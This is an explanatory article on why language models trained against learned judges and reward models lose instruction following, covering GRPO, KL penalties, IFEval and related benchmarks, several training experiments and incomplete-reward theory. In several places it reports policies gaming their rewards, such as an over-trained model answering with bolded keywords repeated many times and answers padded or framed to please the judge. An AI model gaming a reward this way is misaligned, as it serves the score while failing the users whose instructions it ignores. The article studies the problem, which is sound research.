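# Loss of Instruction Following in Models Trained on a Learned Judge's Score

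## How a learned judge trains a model, and how instruction following is tested

Loss of instruction following is a possible side effect of training a language model to earn high scores from another model. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. After the model has learned from a large body of text and from example answers, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A *learned judge* is a model that does this scoring. The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *starting model* is the policy before reinforcement learning.

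Instruction following means doing what the prompt states, including its explicit demands on length, format, wording and content. A judge's score may reflect those demands poorly or not at all, and a policy may get worse at meeting them as its score rises. For example, a user might ask why leaves change color in autumn and want the answer in under 100 words, with no bullet points. Each of these two requirements is a *constraint* that an answer either meets or breaks, and a short program called a *checker* can determine which.

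### One training step

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the loop in outline: the policy answers prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, fills in the outline by comparing several answers to the same prompt with one another. Suppose the policy writes four answers about the leaves, and the judge scores them out of ten:

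| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 180 words in six bullet points, thorough | 8 | +1.63 |
| 90 words of prose, accurate | 6 | 0 |
| 85 words of prose, vague | 5 | −0.82 |
| 140 words of prose, rambling | 5 | −0.82 |

The advantage is the score minus the group's average (here 6), divided by the group's standard deviation (here about 1.22):

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

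A positive advantage raises the probability of an answer and a negative one lowers it. So this step makes the bulleted answer, which breaks both constraints, more likely, and the vague answer, which follows both, less likely. The step doesn't directly change the probability of the accurate 90-word answer, but that probability will probably fall somewhat, because the probability the bulleted answer gains has to come from other answers.

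Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. If all four answers had used bullet points and the judge had taken two points off each, subtracting the average would have cancelled the deduction. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the update cannot reinforce the good explanation while discouraging the bullets around it. Real runs use larger groups (64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath*) and many thousands of prompts, and they cap how far one update can move a token's probability.

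Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, makes the same kind of capped update but takes its baseline from an additional trained model that predicts the reward still to come at each token. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on stored pairs of answers to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one, without a separate judge or fresh answers.

What all this aims at is a single quantity, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write in this form:

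maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π writes, r the judge's score, and π₀ the starting model. The first term is the average score over the policy's own answers. It rises whenever probability moves from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones, regardless of why they score high. The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. To compute the KL divergence, take the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, then average over the policy's answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. An answer that has become ten times as likely enters the average as about 2.3, and the weight β converts the divergence into points of reward. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and β = 0 removes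 the penalty.

*DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, but the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, so this value is of little use for other runs. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers moved toward rewards that a program can check, and that many training setups for reasoning models switch them off. The penalty applies to differences from the reference model whether the trained model ignores a word limit or gives a better explanation, so it is unclear how much it protects instruction following.

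### Reward models and prompted judges

The score r can come from two kinds of learned judge. A *reward model* is a language model that developers have altered to output one number for a prompt and an answer. They train it on pairs of answers in which a rater, usually a person, has picked the better one. The usual method sets the probability that the chosen answer wins to σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and adjusts the model until its scores reproduce the recorded choices. Nobody specifies what the score should measure, so if raters tended to pick longer or tidily formatted answers, the model will score such answers higher.

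A *prompted judge* is a general language model with written grading instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known set from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. These instructions direct the judge to choose the answer that better follows the user's instructions, then list factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also direct the judge not to let length influence the verdict. A 100-word limit is covered only as one of the user's instructions, while depth and level of detail both tend to favor the longer answer. Developers can rewrite such a prompt in minutes, whereas changing what a reward model measures requires new comparisons and new training. But the prompted judge has its own biases, and Wang and colleagues point out that the reward inherits that model's blind spots.

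According to Lambert, prompted judges tend to trail dedicated reward models on the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for instruction following alone. It compared 22 judges' rankings of answers to the same instruction with preferences derived mainly from human annotators' verdicts on each constraint. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, the best dedicated reward model averaged 0.133 and the best general model giving an overall verdict averaged 0.513. A reward model that is good at predicting which answer people like can evidently be nearly useless at telling which answer did as the prompt asked.

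### Three ways a broken constraint can go unpunished

A near-zero correlation does not show what caused it. In the earlier example, three different kinds of judge could have given the bulleted 180-word answer an 8 and the compliant answer a 6.

Three learned judges can each score an answer that breaks a length limit above one that follows it, for different reasons. The first doesn't detect the violation. Its score doesn't depend on whether the answer has 90 words or 180, and the longer, bulleted answer scores higher on other merits. The second detects the violation but gives it little weight, deducting half a point for the length and adding two and a half for the extra detail. The third gives the longer answer a higher score because it rewards length and bullet points themselves. Better detection would help only with the first judge. A larger deduction would fix the second, and the third's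 preference for bullet points would have to be corrected or outweighed.

A researcher can test whether a judge fails to detect a violated instruction, gives the violation little weight, or rewards it. The researcher first asks the judge whether the answer stays under 100 words and avoids bullets. A wrong reply suggests that the judge fails to detect violations. If the reply is right, the researcher reformats the compliant paragraph as bullet points, keeping the wording unchanged, and has the judge score it again. A small drop in score means that the judge gives the violation little weight, and a rise means that it favors bullets even where the prompt forbids them.

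Judges, at least weaker ones, often fail to notice when an answer breaks an instruction. Wen and colleagues gave general models a checklist of constraints and asked which ones each answer broke. People scored 0.744, Gemini 3 Pro 0.681 and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B 0.151 on a measure that combines catching real violations with avoiding false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Numerical and format constraints, the kind in the leaf prompt, were among the easier ones to judge.

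A judge may miss broken constraints when giving an overall score but find them when asked about each constraint directly. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human experts on whether each of 100 answers met all its constraints. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time when its prompt laid out how the constraints had accumulated and asked about each in turn, but only 67% of the time when a standard prompt asked it to rate overall quality from 0 to 10. Any rating above 5 counted as a pass, and a stricter cutoff might have raised agreement. Even so, a training run that uses only the overall rating loses information about constraints that the judge could have supplied.

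### Tests of constraints

The most widely used test is IFEval, introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, each containing one or more constraints of 25 types that a program can check. The types include a word limit and an exact number of bullet points, but not a ban on bullet points.

IFEval reports prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, each in a strict and a loose form, for four scores in total. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the answer meets every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. An answer to the leaf prompt with 90 words and three bullets fails at prompt level and earns one of two at instruction level. Strict scoring checks the answer as written. Loose scoring also checks versions with the markdown asterisks, the first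 line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and passes the answer if any version passes. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives an example where loose scoring seems fair, in which correct JSON after an opening line such as "Sure, here is the answer:" fails the strict check but passes the loose one.

Loose scoring is less fair for the leaf prompt. An answer of 104 words whose first line has six would pass, because the checker may drop that line. Zhou and colleagues warn of this error with word counts. Removing asterisks could also erase the bullet markers that a checker for bullets looks for. In late 2023, the same GPT-4 answers got 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.4% on loose instruction-level accuracy, so a drop of a few points after training is meaningful only if both measurements used the same score.

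Another weakness of IFEval is that developers train on it, or on very similar constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, noted that models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. Their test, IFBench, adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 prompts from real user conversations and uses the same strict and loose scoring as IFEval. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every interrogative one. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%. A policy could keep its IFEval score by training on familiar constraints while getting worse at unfamiliar ones, and IFBench is more likely to detect this. The new constraints are somewhat artificial, as Pyatkin and colleagues concede, since few users care about the ratio of questions to statements.

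A checker also doesn't measure how good the answer is. Pyatkin and colleagues show an over-trained model's reply to a word problem about a flower shop's profits. The prompt asked for certain keywords, a minimum length and some highlighted passages, and the reply was just the keywords in bold, repeated many times.

FollowBench and InFoBench test constraints that no short program can check, such as a humorous tone or advice that fits the user's circumstances. FollowBench has 820 instructions. It starts with a simple request and adds one constraint at each level, up to five. Its hard satisfaction rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint, and its soft rate is the average share of individual constraints met. A third score counts how many consecutive levels a model passes, starting from the first. GPT-4's hard rate fell from 84.7% with one constraint to 61.9% with five. Programs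 grade the closed-ended items, and a language model grades the rest.

In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, had GPT-4 answer them, and reported the share answered yes. For the leaf prompt, the questions might be whether the text explains the color change, whether it stays under 100 words, and whether it avoids bullet points. The bulleted answer would score two thirds if it kept to the word limit, even though the user would have to redo it.

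Because both tests use a model as grader, the grader can miss the same errors as the judge used in training, and the test would then not record a loss. The grader also varies between studies. Jiang and colleagues used a GPT-4 model from late 2023, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), which reports results on IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench, used the smaller GPT-4o mini. The FollowBench scores from these two studies therefore can't safely be compared.

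### Tests of general preference

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are broader tests, in which a prompted judge picks the answer it prefers overall from a pair. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard, which draws its prompts from crowdsourced data, agrees 98.6% with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers. Each evaluation costs about $20. The agreement is good evidence that the test predicts what voters like, but little evidence that it measures whether answers follow constraints, since an answer can win the vote even if it is twice as long as the user allowed.

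A model can do better on one kind of test and worse on the other. Jiang and colleagues found that WizardLM-13B, an open model, beat GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval by 89.2 to 86.3, but passed only 2.2 consecutive levels of FollowBench, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with rewards for passing checkers, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Both scores had risen at an earlier stage, when DPO raised the same model from 72.8 to 81.1 on IFEval and from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Researchers therefore have to measure both, because a gain in general preference doesn't show whether a model has become better or worse at following constraints.

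When constraint scores fall, there are four possible explanations. The reward may not measure instruction following, so nothing in the score keeps the policy from drifting away from it. The judge may score answers that break instructions above answers that follow them, so training teaches the policy to break them. Training on one task may also damage an ability the model learned earlier, which is called forgetting. Or the model may still have the ability, but the long reasoning it writes before its answer prevents it from using that ability.

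## How much instruction following is lost in measured cases

A researcher could measure how much instruction following is lost to a judge by training the same starting model several times on the same prompts and changing only the judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the starting model wrote two answers, a judge scored both, and DPO trained the policy to favor the answer with the higher score. The training was offline, meaning that the judges scored only the starting model's answers and none that the policy wrote later.

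### Five judges and one starting model

Two of the five judges were reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked fourth in July 2025 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. ArmoRM, which combines several learned rewards into one score, ranked 24th.

The other three rewards used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger relative of the starting model, as a prompted judge. In the UltraFeedback method, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the reward was the average. The plain judge gave a single overall score from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 samples.

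For the checklist reward, four small models first answered each prompt with varying success. The 72B model then wrote weighted yes-or-no questions based on the ways such answers could fail. It scored each new answer from 0 to 100 on every question, again over 25 samples. When code could check a requirement exactly, such as the presence of a keyword, a short program also scored the answer 0 or 100, and the reward averaged that score with the judge's. Every checklist included the same question about whether the answer addressed the request directly, without off-topic material. Viswanathan and colleagues added it because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

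The table gives prompt-level accuracy for IFEval and the soft rate for FollowBench. For Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, it gives win rates not corrected for length or style.

| Training | IFEval strict | IFEval loose | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| DPO, Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
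| DPO, ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| DPO, plain judge | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| DPO, checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Supervised distillation | 64.1 | 66.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 | 32.6 | 36.1 |

Strict IFEval accuracy fell by 2.3 to 4.5 points under all four judges other than the checklists, and the FollowBench rate also fell under those four. But scores on InFoBench, which also tests constraints, rose under three of them. InFoBench's questions cover content and style as well as format, so a policy that writes fuller answers could score higher on it while breaking more of IFEval's mechanical rules.

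Skywork produced the largest strict loss and also the largest gains in general preference. Longer answers don't fully explain the gains, since AlpacaEval's length-controlled score also rose, from 36.2 to 41.5. Instruction following can also fall without a gain in preference. Training under the plain judge lowered scores on all three constraint tests and on AlpacaEval, and left Arena-Hard about the same. This judge scored coarsely, giving 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a garbled mixture of languages.

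Strict accuracy also fell by 3.4 points with the UltraFeedback score as the reward, even though instruction following made up a quarter of that score. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried checklists that the 72B model wrote from the prompt alone, without sample answers. The policy trained with these checklists scored 84.3 on InFoBench, as high as with the better checklists, but only 69.5 on strict IFEval.

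The breakdown of FollowBench for Skywork is odd. The share of answers meeting every constraint rose slightly for format constraints, from 60.0% to 62.7%, and fell for constraints on content, from 60.0% to 52.8%. It also fell most on the easiest prompts, from 87.4% to 79.6% with one constraint, while rising from 54.4% to 56.5% with five. If the policy were simply losing track of long lists of demands, the pattern should run the other way. (The same measure is unreliable for UltraFeedback. The published row shares its last three entries with the plain judge's row, and its average doesn't match its own entries.)

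The largest drop in the table, 8.4 points of strict accuracy, came from supervised distillation, which trained the policy to imitate the 72B model's answers and used no judge. Instruction following can therefore decline without a learned judge, so an explanation that concerns only judges is incomplete.

Training on these prompts does not always reduce instruction following. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from the base version of the model, which had no instruction training to lose, strict accuracy rose from 30.5 to 35.9 with checklist training and to 33.5 with supervised training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports two more DPO runs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both used judges that grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and strict accuracy was 73.9 and 76.0, above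 the starting model's 72.5.

### Text around the answer

Under Skywork, the strict score fell by 4.5 points while the loose score rose by 0.8. So the share of prompts that passed only under loose scoring grew from 2.5% to 7.8%, or from about 14 to about 42 of IFEval's 541 prompts.

The likely cause is a cheerful opening line, a closing offer of further help, or more bold type. These additions can make an answer useless to a program, but a person who asked for a short poem might not mind them. Some of the 42 answers may have worse faults that loose scoring can also excuse, such as running slightly over a word limit. The two scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

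*SciIF* (2026) supports the framing explanation with evidence from training in the opposite direction. It reports that reinforcement learning with a reward from verifiers that check constraints raised strict IFEval accuracy from 80.41% to 83.18%. Part of the gain came from removing preambles and comments about the answer, which the model had often included before this training when the prompt demanded a tight format.

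Framing text explains much less of the loss under the other judges. With UltraFeedback, the strict score fell by 3.4 points and the loose score by 3.5, so trimming could not repair the additional failures. The plain judge and ArmoRM are in between. Even the checklist policy seems to have added some framing, since its loose score rose by 2.3 points and its strict score by only 0.1.

### Creative rubrics and constraint rubrics

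In online training, the judge keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B this way, with rubrics from a bank of more than 10,000, and released the result as Rubicon-preview. The first phase focused on instruction following, with programs checking some of the constraints. The second moved on to creative and emotional tasks.

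Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tested Rubicon-preview and its starting model under one protocol, averaging three runs. Rubicon-preview scored higher than its starting model on Arena-Hard (39.2, up from 30.6) and on two writing tests, but lower on strict IFEval accuracy (82.7, down from 85.4) and IFBench (33.7, down from 35.9). The standard deviations on IFEval and IFBench were 1.0 or less, so the drops are probably real for this model.

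Weng and colleagues caution that their comparison is not controlled. This applies mainly to the contrast with their own policy, which started from the same model but had different data, rewards and settings. The before-and-after figures for Rubicon-preview have a narrower problem. Its training combined two phases, many kinds of task and several kinds of reward, and the figures don't show which of these caused the fall.

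Huang and colleagues measured a drop on IFEval, from 83.55 to 81.70, but gains on two other tests of constraints. Scores rose from 35.8 to 40.3 on Collie, where the model must write text under constructed constraints, and from 54.7 to 60.8 on IFScale, which tests how many instructions a model can follow at once. Those two results alone would suggest that the training improved instruction following.

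In their more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues trained on the two kinds of task separately. Training only on creativity and empathy rubrics lowered the policy's scores by 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie. Training only on instruction-following rubrics improved compliance with constraints but lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2 points. They call this a "seesaw effect" and suspect that the objectives conflict. Training on both kinds of task together often lowered overall performance, so they trained in phases.

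The loss is unsurprising given the creative rubric, which covers an answer's emotional connection with the user, its insight and its style. The rubric's guiding principle is that the evaluation "transcends mere functional correctness". Following a word limit could affect such a score only indirectly. In the later stages of the full run, answers that opened by praising the question or that praised themselves scored zero, so such praise is an unlikely source of Rubicon-preview's remaining loss.

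### Training in stages

Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) measured how a chat training stage affects constraint-following that a model has just learned in *CARE-RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 prompts in each of three domains. The math reward checked the final answer, the instruction-following reward came from a rule-based checker, and the chat reward came from a learned judge. The instruction-following column below averages IFEval and IFBench scores, with four sampled answers per prompt.

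| Training of Qwen3-4B | Math | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Math only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instruction following only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| Instruction following, then chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| Instruction following, then chat, then math | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |

Chat training raised the instruction-following score by 2.0 points when it came first, but lowered it by 1.7 points when it came after the instruction-following stage. One possible reason is that the untrained model had little instruction-following ability to lose, whereas the later model had just gained 9.9 points. The later model still had about four fifths of that gain after the chat and math stages. Math-only training, which used no learned judge, lowered the score by 1.1 points.

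The two chat runs may have used different judges. Zhang and colleagues say their chat reward came from PA-GRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on grading examples from a stronger model. For each prompt, PA-GRM decides whether to grade by overall impression or by rubric, writes out the considerations or criteria, and scores every answer against them. Its scoring prompt includes a penalty for content that violates instructions. However, the staged run's final scores are identical to those of a "Standard Cascade", which the paper describes as having no PA-GRM. In a related variant without PA-GRM, Qwen3-8B scored the chat answers directly, so the staged run probably used this simpler judge too. If the chat-only run used PA-GRM, the two runs differed in both judge and training order, and comparing them can't separate the effects.

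*CARE-RL* combines PA-GRM with a second remedy that acts on the weights. When a stage ends, the method finds the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the change in each layer's weights. During later stages, it splits each proposed update into movement along those directions and a remainder. It multiplies movement that continues an earlier change by 1.2 and movement that reverses one by 0.2, and leaves the remainder unchanged.

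To test whether these directions carry the learned ability, Zhang and colleagues edited the model trained only on instruction following. That model scored 28.7 before this training and 38.6 after it. It scored 37.8 when they kept only the leading directions of the update, and 30.1 when they removed them. A later training stage could therefore seriously weaken instruction following by reversing a small part of the earlier update.

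Protecting those directions helped only modestly. The staged run ended at 36.7 with neither remedy, 37.0 with PA-GRM alone, 37.5 with the weight method alone and 38.1 with both. The standard deviations on IFEval and IFBench were each about one point, and all training used a single random seed. The 0.2-point drop after the math stage is well within the noise, and the drop after math-only training is not much easier to distinguish from it.

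### Larger losses, and gains, in online training

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) measured the largest fall in instruction following under a learned judge, in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. They trained a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters online against a reward model using RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt, here two at a time. The IFEval score fell from 59.6 to 47.0 while Arena-Hard rose from 6.5 to 21.8. Without the KL penalty, IFEval fell to 44.1.

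Much of the apparent improvement seems to come from longer answers. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 3.5 to 18.2, but only from 5.2 to 7.3 after correcting for length. Çağatan and colleagues then kept the same reward model but replaced the usual cap on each update with a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its previous version. IFEval ended at 55.6 and Arena-Hard at 20.1. The IFEval loss shrank from 12.6 points to 4.0 with little drop in preference scores, so the size of the loss depends on the optimizer as well as the judge.

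Weng and colleagues tested the judge itself more cleanly by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, online under different rewards with the same prompts, settings and budget. Training with a newer and smaller Skywork reward model lowered strict IFEval accuracy from 57.1 to 56.1 but raised IFBench from 13.4 to 17.9. Training with a prompted judge that gave only an overall score from 0 to 10 raised IFEval to 64.6, and adding rubrics and checkers to that judge raised IFEval to 69.2.

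Training on an overall score from a prompted judge was thus followed by a gain of 7.5 points here and a loss of 3.6 in the checklist study. The experiments differ in the starting model, the judge and the training method, any of which might matter. The prompts might matter too, since more than a third of those Weng and colleagues used came from a collection with many explicit constraints. *Autorubric* (2026) reports another gain with prompts of this kind. Its judge scored answers to a few hundred instruction-following prompts, using about seven expert-written criteria for each prompt. After training, performance held steady or improved on eight of nine types of IFEval constraint.

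Constraints in prompts are of little use if the judge can't assess whether answers meet them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training models, reports that instruction-following prompts were unsuitable for the stage that used a Skywork reward model, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether answers met complex constraints. With another, varied set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while instruction following got worse.

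These online results shouldn't be averaged with the DPO results, because an online policy can keep finding new answers that the judge scores highly and may end up much further from the model it started from. The online runs also vary, with changes in IFEval scores ranging from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 12.

### How much of this is noise

On IFEval, one point of prompt-level accuracy is about five prompts, and training can change the verdict on many more prompts than the net gain or loss. In the *SciIF* run, 48 prompts went from fail to pass, but the net gain was only 15, so 33 must have gone from pass to fail. If each of those 81 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the net shift would typically have been about nine prompts, or 1.7 points.

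If the DPO runs in the checklist study changed a similar number of verdicts, chance could easily explain ArmoRM's strict loss of 2.3 points but could not easily explain Skywork's loss of 4.5. The losses under the other two judges would be borderline. The checklist policy's gain of 0.1 amounts to no change. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute slight differences on IFEval to noise, because all the models they trained showed moderate variance on it.

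Strict accuracy fell under all four judges, but this is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be, because every run shares the same starting model and test prompts. If the starting model's score of 72.5 was a little high by chance, all four losses look larger than they are.

Random variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty, and testing one finished model three times, as with Rubicon-preview, doesn't reveal that variation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which covers rubric training on health questions, reports that scores on single benchmarks vary far more between random seeds than the average across benchmarks does. The paper therefore uses individual benchmark scores only to rank methods, not to measure the size of an effect.

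## First explanation: the reward leaves instruction following out

Leaving instruction following out of the reward doesn't by itself explain why it declines, because a behavior the reward ignores could also stay the same. Instruction following would decline if raising the score used up something it also needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that when attributes compete in this way, maximizing an incomplete reward can eventually make people worse off by any amount.

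### The incomplete-reward theorem

In their model, L attributes describe the state of the world. For a language model, these might include accuracy, depth and compliance with constraints. Utility, which measures how good a state is for people, rises with every attribute. The reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. A shared resource limits all L attributes, so once it is used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall.

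The only assumptions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make about how the optimizer works are that it moves through feasible states and eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go. If it settles at some state, every attribute missing from the reward must be at its minimum. If compliance were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resource to increase accuracy and get a higher reward, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

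This may do little harm if the floor is high. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it does a lot of harm:

- For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one attribute missing from the reward has a low enough floor.

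Under these conditions, optimization eventually lowers utility to u or below, however low u is, although a lower u may require a lower floor. The compactness condition is also necessary for this guarantee. Without it, an optimizer can maximize some incomplete reward while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The proof starts with all the feasible states whose utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest reward. Lowering an attribute that the reward omits frees some of the resource, which can then raise an attribute that the reward includes. If the floor allows this, the new state is feasible and has a higher reward than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. Every other feasible state with a reward that high also has utility below u, and an optimizer that keeps raising the reward must end up among these states.

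For example, let quality q and compliance c share a budget, q + c = 1. True utility is ln q + ln c, and the reward is ln q. Because of the logarithms, losing a given amount of quality or compliance lowers true utility more when less of it is left.

| q | c | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.61 | −1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.22 | −1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.11 | −2.41 |
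| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −4.62 |

Training that starts at q = 0.2 improves utility until q reaches 0.5, but once q passes 0.8, people are worse off than before training. The last step in the table raises the reward by about 0.1 and lowers utility by 2.2. Compliance falls throughout, even while utility is rising, so a lower IFEval score alone doesn't show that training has gone too far.

Ordinary answers probably meet some constraints anyway, such as a request to reply in English, and this limits the damage. If compliance can't fall below 0.2, training ends with q = 0.8 and a utility of −1.83.

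Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the reward, and utility eventually fell below its starting level each time.

### What the shared resource could be

The theorem applies to a language model only if its attributes compete. They could compete for length. When a user asks for under 100 words, each sentence of extra detail uses up some of those words. *Rufus-Air* gives some evidence of this. Its instruction-following stage used rubrics that covered only what an answer had to contain, and final answers became shorter over training. *Rufus-Air* explains this by saying that padding sometimes breaks a constraint. But length can't explain every case, since a ban on bullet points doesn't use up any words and a minimum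 word count favors longer answers.

The shared budget could also be something more general, such as computation or the model's capacity to attend to several aims at once. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) takes a limited budget as an axiom because all inference uses finite computation. But a finite resource needn't be scarce. A 90-word answer takes less computation than a 180-word one, so following a 90-word limit saves computation. Competition for attention is more plausible, because the model has to account for both the content and the constraints when it chooses each token. The paper leaves experimental tests of its predictions to future work, so for now the shared budget is well supported only for length, and only for some constraints.

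### Workers with several tasks

The idea comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests measured. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and bears the burden of that effort, and the employer can base pay only on measured results.

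What happens to the unmeasured task depends on how the tasks interact. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines the terms, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. Suppose that the employer can measure the first of two tasks exactly and the second not at all. If the worker puts some effort into both, the best rate of pay for the first task is

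α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the second task's own marginal cost rises. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the worker takes from the second task for each unit added to the first. The best rate of pay is therefore the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate is higher than B₁, because paying for test scores then encourages creative teaching too.

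In an extreme case, the best contract has no performance pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure punctuality but not care or courtesy. If the job is worthless without care, and time spent on punctuality is time taken from care, any bonus for punctuality does more harm than good. A fixed wage works here only because the contractor will do some careful work without a bonus. Similarly, if a starting language model already follows instructions reasonably well, a developer might do better to leave it alone than to train it on an incomplete reward.

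Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this line of work to reward design. They argue that a reward, like a contract, can't cover every circumstance, and that errors in it are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also note that a worker has their own interests, whereas the developer sets an AI system's goal, so conflict with the system arises only where the stated reward differs from what people want. The worker's cost of effort has no obvious counterpart in a policy. The comparison with teachers therefore can't establish that quality and compliance are substitutes in a language model.

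Wang and Huang's version of the 1991 model allows for a partial loss. They weight an unmeasured attribute at (1 − λ) times its true importance, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward rather than people's actual aims drives the policy's behavior. In the example above, λ = 0.5 would leave compliance at a third of the budget instead of zero. Most of the measured losses were a few points, which looks more like a partial loss than a complete one. But Wang and Huang estimate λ from the policy's behavior, so some value of λ could fit a loss of almost any size.

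### Ties between equally good answers

Suppose instead that quality and compliance don't conflict. The judge gives a 6 to two accurate answers about the leaves, one with 90 words and one with 130, and no answer scores higher. A policy earns the same reward whether it always writes the short one, always writes the long one, or mixes them. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) bases a weaker version of the incomplete-reward explanation on ties like this.

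Xu splits the true reward into the training reward and a missing part, here a reward for following instructions. Proposition 3.1 gives a condition under which a policy that is optimal for the training reward falls short of the best possible true reward. This happens if the policy sometimes reaches a point where one possible next token is among the best under the training reward and is also better, under the missing part, than what the policy does on average. The proof is that choosing this token increases the missing part without lowering the training reward.

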